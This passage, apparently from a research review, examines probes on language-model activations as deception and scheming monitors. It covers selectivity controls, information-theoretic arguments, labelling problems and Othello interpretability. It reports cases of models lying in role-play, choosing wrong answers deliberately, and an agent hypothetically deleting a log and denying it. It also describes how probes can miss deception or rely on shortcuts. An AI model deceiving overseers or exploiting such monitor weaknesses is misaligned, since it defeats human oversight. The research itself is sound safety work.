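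Low selectivity isn't always a reason to reject a probe. Hewitt and Liang also tested probes that predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. An MLP reached 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe that uses products of the two words' coordinates. The MLP's selectivity was −0.7, so it did slightly better on the control task than on the real one. After they chose settings with selectivity in mind, a two-layer MLP still reached 92.8% and the simpler probe 91.0%, so some of the grammatical information probably needs a more flexible probe.

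Selectivity can also change how we interpret a layer sweep. The linear probe's tagging accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. The first layer may score higher only because it makes each word's identity easier to read. A linear probe on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input reached 96.3%, so high accuracy may depend little on what a model has learned about context.

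*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its method, which extracts tags by prompting the language model, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. The model doesn't contain the random tags, but it does contain the word identities needed to look them up, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

### A control task for deception

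Word-based controls don't carry over directly to deception, because a deception label applies to a whole answer, and most answers occur only once. If a researcher gave every answer a random label, no probe could predict the labels of new answers. Control accuracy would be about 50% for both a linear probe and a huge MLP, so selectivity wouldn't measure their capacity.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on labels shuffled between whole sequences. On a task with two equally common labels, the control probes' mean accuracies stayed between 49.8 and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. This is good evidence that the real probes weren't just using a token's position in the sequence, but it doesn't test how much they could compute for themselves.

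A useful control needs something that recurs in both training and test data, as words do in tagging. For deception, the obvious candidate is the scenario, such as a particular role-play or question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a model for this. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning (copying it into another run) will succeed. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. Replacing "position" with "scenario" gives two controls for deception:

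- The origin control gives all answers from one scenario the same random label. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the scenario.
- The within-scenario control shuffles the real labels among the answers to each scenario, which preserves the share of lies in each one.

Suppose 80% of answers are lies in half the scenarios and 20% are in the other half. A probe that detects only the scenario gets an AUROC of 0.80, even though it can't distinguish a lie from an honest answer to the same question. It would also get about 0.80 on the within-scenario control, so its selectivity would be about zero. In the chain-of-thought study, all 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity on the equivalent test, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

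These controls measure memorisation, but a probe can also compute a label using a rule that needs almost no memory. Comparing belief with assertion takes two hidden units. An MLP with only 10 hidden units might fail to memorise hundreds of random scenario labels, and so appear highly selective, while still doing the comparison itself.

A control for this would test both probes on an arbitrary combination of two features. A researcher could pick two properties that linear probes read easily, such as whether a question is about science and whether the answer is in the past tense, and label an example positive when exactly one holds. If a linear probe fails on this label and the MLP succeeds, the MLP can evidently combine features that the model hasn't combined in a linearly readable form. The MLP's success at detecting deception would then be weak evidence that the model compared its answer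 with its belief.

More capacity doesn't always let a probe recover information the model doesn't represent. *Refit the Probe* compared linear and MLP probes on small models trained with supervision on either content or size alone. The MLP was slightly better at recovering content from the models supervised on content. It was generally worse on the models supervised only on size, with accuracies of 0.525 and 0.517 at two transformer layers where the linear probe had 0.560 and 0.572.

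Selectivity also doesn't rule out shortcuts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that a probe succeeds because the representation encodes the property. But a probe that detects an instruction to lie rather than lies themselves, as Kumar's seem to have done, would also look very selective, because it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

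### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They regard probing as a way to estimate mutual information between the label Y and the representation R. For any probe,

I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − average loss

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and both terms on the right are in bits. With equally common honest and deceptive answers, H(Y) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has an average loss of 0.6 bits on new examples, the activations contain at least 0.4 bits about the label. If an MLP has a loss of 0.3, they contain at least 0.7. The better probe gives the tighter bound, and the linear probe has only underestimated what is there.

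On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the label or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language partly means having memorised its words. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) narrows the dispute over controls by showing that randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is equivalent to randomising the representations.

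The mutual-information argument is correct, but its conclusion weakens the case for probing. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would therefore reveal something about language and nothing about the representation. For deception, a perfect probe on all of a frozen model's activations would measure how well the text predicts the label. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future research focus on how easily a probe can extract information.

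Their experiments show that, with limited data, even a thorough search for the best probe can miss information that is certainly present. They compared activations from BERT, a transformer language model, with fastText vectors, which represent each word in the same way in every context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they identify both the word and its context. But the estimates were lower for BERT in six of 11 languages, and the largest gap, in Turkish, was 4.2% of the total uncertainty. Each estimate came from the best of 50 probes.

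A useful version of their comparison for safety monitors is between a probe on activations and the best available classifier that reads only the text. *Conditional probing* (2021) develops a related measure of how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline. In the FIBS agent tests, the best probe beat the best text monitor by only 0.010 AUROC on SHADE-Arena, so most of the signal there was available without activations.

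### Usable information and description length

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute. They use an encrypted message as an example. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original message, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. For a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, usable information is

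I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve with X as input, and H_V(Y) is the lowest achievable without X. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

In the example of belief and assertion, if all four combinations are equally common, the activation has 1 bit of mutual information with the label. Its usable information is zero for linear probes and 1 bit for MLPs. If a later layer of the language model compares the two and writes the result along a separate direction, the usable information for linear probes also rises to 1 bit.

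Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Similarly, concatenating layers can give a probe more linearly usable information even when the total information hasn't changed.

They also prove that estimates of usable information become less certain as the family grows more complex and more certain with more examples. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best probe therefore works well only if there is enough data to train that probe and measure its loss.

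The theory doesn't determine which family of probes to use for deciding what a model represents. Linear probes are a natural choice because each part of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. But the model then applies nonlinear steps, so it could use a signal that no linear probe detects. A nonlinear probe may succeed by making a comparison that the model makes later, makes in a different form, or never makes.

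Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress the labels, but the bits needed to communicate the probe count towards the total.

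In one version, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block takes the full number of bits. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, and each label in the next block takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability their probe gives to the correct label. They retrain after every block.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common honest and deceptive labels, which would cost 1,000 bits without a probe. Two probes learn at different speeds:

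| Labels sent | Cost per label, fast learner | Cost per label, slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |
| Next 100 | 0.5 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Next 300 | 0.3 bits | 0.6 bits |
| Last 500 | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Total | 290 bits | 420 bits |

Both probes end up equally good, but one needs more examples to get there. Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, directly measures how many bits it takes to describe the probe's weights.

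They applied both methods to Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the variational code took up 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer, it took up 470 kilobits for the random tags and 85 for the real ones. Training also removed unneeded hidden units, and on that layer the second and third weight matrices were left with 272 and 260 inputs for the random tags, and 55 and 35 for the real ones.

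Code length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the probe's settings. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of 10 settings, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all 10.

Description length is a sensible way to compare probes with similar scores, because it favours those that learn a rule from few examples or with few weights. But it has the same weakness as selectivity. An instruction to lie would make the labels extremely easy to compress. Comparing belief and assertion also takes very little code, whether the language model or the probe does it.

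### Information that the model doesn't use

Even information that a simple probe reads easily may play no part in the model's behaviour. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by training models on data where a particular property could not help with the task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish the answers.

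Probes could still tell past from present tense in the resulting sentence vectors. For one recurrent model, they were 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Results were similar when probes predicted whether the subject and object were singular or plural.

Most of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors and trained on the full dataset, tense accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In a separate synthetic experiment, models encoded a property well above chance even though it was random noise for their task.

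These were small models from an earlier generation, and their probes were MLPs with 200 hidden units, so the probes may have computed part of the answer themselves. But the distinction matters for deception too. A model may represent a sentence as false because it is quoting someone, writing fiction or checking a claim, so detecting that representation doesn't show that the model is using the falsehood to mislead anyone.

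### When accurate prediction is enough

For a safety monitor, it may not matter in practice whether the language model or the probe worked out the answer, as long as the monitor correctly identifies the bad cases.

A probe can reasonably compute the answer itself when the text determines the label. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful regardless of how the model represents it. A probe on such requests is a text classifier that needs little extra compute because it reuses computation the model has to do anyway, as in Anthropic's production system. The sensible tests are its error rates on new kinds of attack, the compute it uses and how it compares with a classifier that takes the text as input, and selectivity isn't essential.

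The reply fails when we want to know what a particular model believes or intends. A probe that computes for itself whether a statement is true will flag honest mistakes as lies, such as when a model says a drug is safe because it wrongly believes so. The probe will also miss lies on subjects where its training labels are wrong, as they could well be if the model knows more than the people who wrote them.

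Scheming is the extreme case, because an aligned model and a scheming one can produce identical transcripts. To tell them apart, a probe must use a difference in their activations, as the FIBS probe did with identical denials. If a careful reader could tell true from false in the test data, a high score doesn't show that a probe can do this, because a probe could also score well by computing the answer from the text.

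To test whether a probe computes the answer itself, a researcher could run the same transcript through two versions of a model, one trained to believe a claim and the other to disbelieve it, and use the probe to score whether asserting the claim is a lie. A probe that computes the claim's truth itself, rather than detecting the model's belief, should give similar scores for both versions. The versions' weights will also differ in other ways, so the test needs control pairs in which training changed the model but not the relevant belief.

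### Labels that no probe can supply

Testing for intent requires examples where researchers know what the model intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that adequate examples don't yet exist. Chughtai also co-wrote the original Llama probe study. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and identifies three problems with labelling it.

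A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user called Alice causes false beliefs, but it may simply be responding to the name. To show that it is acting strategically, a researcher would have to vary what Alice seems to believe and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

One test from the MASK honesty benchmark has the model role-play a secret service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are still safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the scene like fiction, describing its posture and steady voice. When the researchers asked models whether such prompts were likely in real use, the larger, newer models generally rated most of them unconvincing. The insider-trading test, which several probe studies use, also assigns the model a character.

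The researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon this claim. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. A benchmark might label "I am Qwen" as a lie when the instructions have changed what the model believes about itself.

Some answers are ambiguous for other reasons. In an early version of a Liars' Bench test, the user says the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help make a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained it had done so deliberately. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to combine a refusal with the required format, since a model trying to deceive the user would not announce it.

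If every deceptive example in the training data is also role-play, "the model intends to deceive" and "the model is playing a deceptive character" fit the labels equally well. A larger probe can't resolve ambiguities like this, just as it can't remove a shortcut from the training data.

Wrong labels can also make the better detector look worse. Suppose 30% of the answers that a benchmark labels deceptive are harmless role-play. A perfect detector of strategic deception would give them the same low score as the honest answers, and its AUROC would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. A detector that can't distinguish role-play from strategic deception could have an AUROC of 1.

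Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem:

- Researchers can label known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, much as FIBS does. Such examples are easier to produce, but someone still has to establish what the model believes and decide how to treat fiction.
- A model's written reasoning sometimes states an intention to deceive, which gives a clear label. A probe trained on these cases may learn to detect the statement, and the labels will miss deception that the model doesn't write down.
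- Fine-tuning can try to implant a belief that the model then lies about. Researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief, which is hard if they have also trained it to hide it.

They accept that a detector trained on simple deception might also work on strategic deception. But nobody could show that it does without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, and a developer would need that evidence before pausing a deployment because of a probe's warning.

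Different cases of deception may also share no internal signal. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no internal feature for that tactic, because each move comes from a separate search. If deception arose similarly, a high-capacity probe could still learn what it usually looks like from the training data, but there would be little reason to expect the probe to recognise new forms.

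Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents that take real actions, because an action can contradict what the agent says. If an agent deletes a log and then denies it, that is better evidence than two conflicting statements in a chat. The agent's behaviour may still be a reflex learned in training, so researchers would have to investigate the cause before using the behaviour as a label.

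## What is lost in interpretability

A linear probe produces a direction as well as a score. Researchers can use the direction to investigate why the probe flagged an input and whether the signal affects the model's behaviour. Combining several layers makes this harder, and a nonlinear probe has no single direction to study.

### What a single direction allows

Researchers can compare a probe's direction with other directions. If a deception probe's direction nearly matches that of a role-play probe, the deception probe may be responding to fiction. Researchers can also score each token separately to see which words make the probe flag a text, and rank a large set of texts by score to see what the top ones have in common.

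The score also splits into contributions from parts of the model. The residual stream is a sum of vectors o₁, …, o_M, each added by one component, such as an attention head, so

w·h = w·o₁ + w·o₂ + ⋯ + w·o_M

If one attention head contributes most of a probe's score, a researcher can check which earlier tokens that head attends to. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives this as a reason for the interest in linear representations.

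A direction also makes it easy to intervene. A researcher can add a multiple of w to the activations while the model generates text, or remove their component along w. If adding it makes lies more common and removing it makes them rarer, the direction probably influences lying. Probe accuracy alone can't show this, because the activations may contain information the model doesn't use.

A good direction for detection can be a poor one for intervention. In the earlier deletion example, the best probe subtracts a second coordinate from the first to cancel background variation, such as the topic. Adding the probe's direction to the activations would therefore also change the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with lying.

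Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions, from a probe that adjusts for such variation to the plain difference between class means. They kept the side effect on neutral text constant and studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for changing behaviour was closer to the difference between means than the best probe was.

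Regression probes without a penalty can do much worse. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that such a probe weights each principal component by the component's covariance with the label divided by the component's variance. A component that barely varies can therefore get a huge weight from a tiny chance covariance, unless an L2 penalty shrinks that weight.

An experiment on Llama-2-7B tested this with probes for a person's birth year. It replaced the value along the probe's direction in one person's activations with the value from a second person's. If the model uses that direction, its predicted birth decade should move towards the second person's. The unpenalised probe left the squared error at 13.7, the same as no intervention, while a penalised probe lowered it to 7.1. A direction trained for successful interventions lowered it to 6.4.

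A probe can be accurate on held-out examples even when its direction has little effect on the model's output. On a small transformer, the unpenalised probe's held-out error was about a tenth of the penalised probe's, yet moving activations along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty by its effect on interventions. Their theory covers regression on continuous quantities, whereas most deception probes use logistic regression, usually with a penalty, so these probes may be less affected.

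### Linear probes on several layers

An average of linear probes keeps one direction per layer, and each can be studied like the direction of a single probe. The overall score is the sum of one term per layer, so it's easy to see which layers contributed to a high score. Geometry-Lite's named features also help with interpretation, by describing how the scores change with depth.

Per-layer directions also allow interventions at several depths. *RAPTOR* (2026) fits a penalised logistic probe to each layer and steers the model layer by layer. It counts an attempt as successful when the same probe's probability rises above 0.9999, or falls below 0.0001 for steering in the opposite direction. By itself, this shows that the edit changed the probe's output, but not that it changed the model's behaviour.

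A concatenated linear probe also has one direction per layer, but the individual weights can be unstable. Suppose it reads x₁ from layer 20 and a near-copy, x₂ = x₁ + e, from layer 21. If x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and e is independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two inputs have a correlation of 0.995. Very different weights then give nearly the same score:

| Weight on layer 20 | Weight on layer 21 | Score |
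|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | x₁ + 0.5e |
| 1 | 0 | x₁ |
| 0 | 1 | x₁ + e |
| 3 | −2 | x₁ − 2e |

Even the last score has a correlation of 0.98 with x₁. But taken at face value, the first row suggests that the layers matter equally, the second that only layer 20 matters, and the fourth that a high value at layer 21 is evidence of honesty.

The data determine the sum of the weights much more precisely than either weight alone. In a linear regression on 1,000 examples with label noise of standard deviation 1, the standard error is 0.03 for the sum and 0.32 for each weight. Retraining on a new sample could easily change the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2.

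An L2 penalty makes the weights more repeatable because it favours a nearly even split between layers. The squares of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.5, while those of 3 and −2 add up to 13. But the penalty produces this even split, so the split doesn't show which layer the model uses.

A researcher can get a more stable description by regrouping the weights. If u is the update that layer 21 adds, then h₂₁ = h₂₀ + u, and

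w₂₀·h₂₀ + w₂₁·h₂₁ = (w₂₀ + w₂₁)·h₂₀ + w₂₁·u

The combined weight w₂₀ + w₂₁ applies to everything already present at layer 20, and it is 1 in every row of the example table. The weight on the update is still uncertain because the update varies so little. Researchers can also drop one layer, refit the probe and measure how much the AUROC falls. If the layers are near-copies, dropping either one would hardly lower it, which correctly shows that either layer is enough.

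### Explanations from a nonlinear probe

An MLP probe offers only local explanations. For a given activation, some hidden units are active and the rest output zero. While that set stays the same, the probe behaves like a linear probe with the direction

gradient = Σ vᵢuᵢ, summed over the active units

where uᵢ holds the input weights of unit i and vᵢ is its output weight. Another activation can turn on other units and give a different direction.

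The earlier example of belief (a) and assertion (b) shows that gradients can point in opposite directions for two honest answers. The score |a + b| is 2 for honest answers and 0 for lies. For an honest assertion (a = b = +1), the gradient is (1, 1), so raising a makes the answer look more honest. For an honest denial (a = b = −1), the gradient is (−1, −1), so raising a makes the answer look more deceptive. The two gradients average to zero, which would wrongly suggest that neither feature matters.

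Order-by-order polynomial probes keep a separate linear part that researchers can inspect, but the gradients of their higher-order terms depend on the input. The gradients of the joint probes in the FIBS study also depend on the input, and they span several layers and tokens.

Researchers can still intervene through a nonlinear probe. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) trains an MLP with two hidden layers to recognise tones or debate styles in a language model's activations. The method then uses the MLP's gradient to change the activations in steps, recalculating it along the way, to raise the score of the wanted style and lower that of the unwanted one. Each activation can therefore get its own correction, but researchers have no single vector to compare or trace through the model.

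Following the gradient of a probe's score can also raise the score without changing the model's behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways to steer a model towards correct answers, including steering along a probe's weight vector and along the gradient of a probe's score. None consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions, although the tests were small.

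In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) use gradients of the language model's own output, instead of a probe, to make one continuation more likely and another less likely. They report that their method was more reliable than earlier methods on two benchmarks. The method can change an output, but it doesn't explain why a separate deception probe raised an alarm.

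### The Othello case

The best-known example of a nonlinear probe being replaced by a linear one comes from Othello. In this board game, players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, never the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

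Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, while an MLP probe's error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer. On an untrained network, both kinds of probe had errors of about 26%, with the MLP probe barely better. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

To check whether the model used this representation, they changed its activations by following the MLP probe's gradient until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They did this at several layers in turn, since later layers would otherwise still use information from before the edit. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12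 with one. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues used the same trained model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe could now read the board almost perfectly. The lowest error at any layer in each study was:

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
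|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | – | 0.4% |

Adding one vector at each layer could also edit the board, with no gradient steps. Flipping a disc this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the MLP method and 2.72 with no edit. For erasing a disc, the averages were 0.02, 0.11 and 2.73.

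The linear directions led to further findings about the model. The direction for "empty" pointed nearly opposite to what the first layer's attention heads write when a move has been played, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that had just been flipped. Subtracting it reduced errors on the corresponding edited boards from 1.69 to 0.49.

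The MLP probe also helped explain the model's predictions in terms of the board, though not how the model computes the board. Li and colleagues used the probe to edit the model's representation of one square at a time and recorded how much each edit changed the probability of the predicted move. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered most were those that made the move legal.

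### When the label is the problem

Black and white are harder to read because their relation to "mine" and "yours" changes every turn. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when mt is +1 and white when it is −1. This has the same form as belief and assertion, where a linear probe fails and an MLP with two hidden units succeeds.

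*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the original MLP probe computed the board itself. The poor results on the untrained network and the successful edits make this unlikely. The probe probably did only the last step, converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white. Its success was therefore evidence that the model tracked the board, but was misleading about how the model represented it.

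*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) supports this by measuring how well simple facts about the moves predict the board. Predicting whether each square is black, white or empty from who placed each disc, ignoring later flips, gives a baseline accuracy of 0.80. The linear probe's accuracy is lower, at 0.74, so it provides no evidence that the model tracks flips. When the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, the baseline is 0.81 and the linear probe reaches 0.99.

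When an MLP probe clearly beats a linear one, it is therefore worth trying other labels before concluding that the representation is nonlinear. One test is to split the data by context and fit a linear probe to each part. In Othello, separate probes for black's and white's turns would each classify the disc colours well, but with the weights for black and white swapped. The reversed scores that Moustafa and colleagues found for some lies might have a similar cause, although nobody has identified the variable that would correspond to whose turn it is.

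Othello is an unusually favourable case because the moves determine the board exactly, the model was trained only on the game, and the better labels follow from the game's symmetry. For deception, there is no agreed state to compare a probe's output with, and there may be no relabelling that makes it linear. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to several language models but still used Othello.

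Whether edits through a probe succeed can depend on the environment the model was trained on. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same kind of transformer on Othello and three simpler versions of it. Probes could read the board in every version, but each simplification of the rules made edits less successful. In a simulated world of moving discs, edits through probes for the discs' continuous positions failed, but edits through a map trained in the opposite direction, from positions to activations, worked. A failed edit along a probe's direction therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks a usable representation.

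### When the loss matters

If developers can validate a monitor by its error rates, as they can for one that screens requests for help with cyberattacks, it is reasonable to give up the linear direction for fewer errors. A reviewer can see from a flagged request why it is harmful, so knowing which hidden units were active would add little. A linear direction may not explain much either, as the unpenalised birth-year probe shows.

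This argument is weaker for scheming, because researchers have no trustworthy examples for measuring error rates. Inspecting a probe can then reveal faults that the available tests miss, such as the way Yoo and Skapars's role-play probe seems to rely on explicit wording. Such a shortcut is harder to find when its effect on the score varies between inputs.

When a probe flags an ordinary-looking answer for scheming, researchers may also need an explanation that the transcript can't provide. A nonlinear probe that scores each token can still show where the score rose. But to claim that the model has a hidden aim, researchers would need evidence that the signal reflects that aim and influences what the model does. Intervening along a direction is a simple way to start testing this. Edits through an MLP probe leave more doubt about whether they changed the aim or only the probe's score.

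A developer can use a nonlinear probe to raise alarms and a linear one to help investigate them. This works best when both flag the same answer. If only the nonlinear probe flags an answer, the linear probe's direction will be of little help in explaining the alarm, even though the developer may have added the nonlinear probe to catch such cases.
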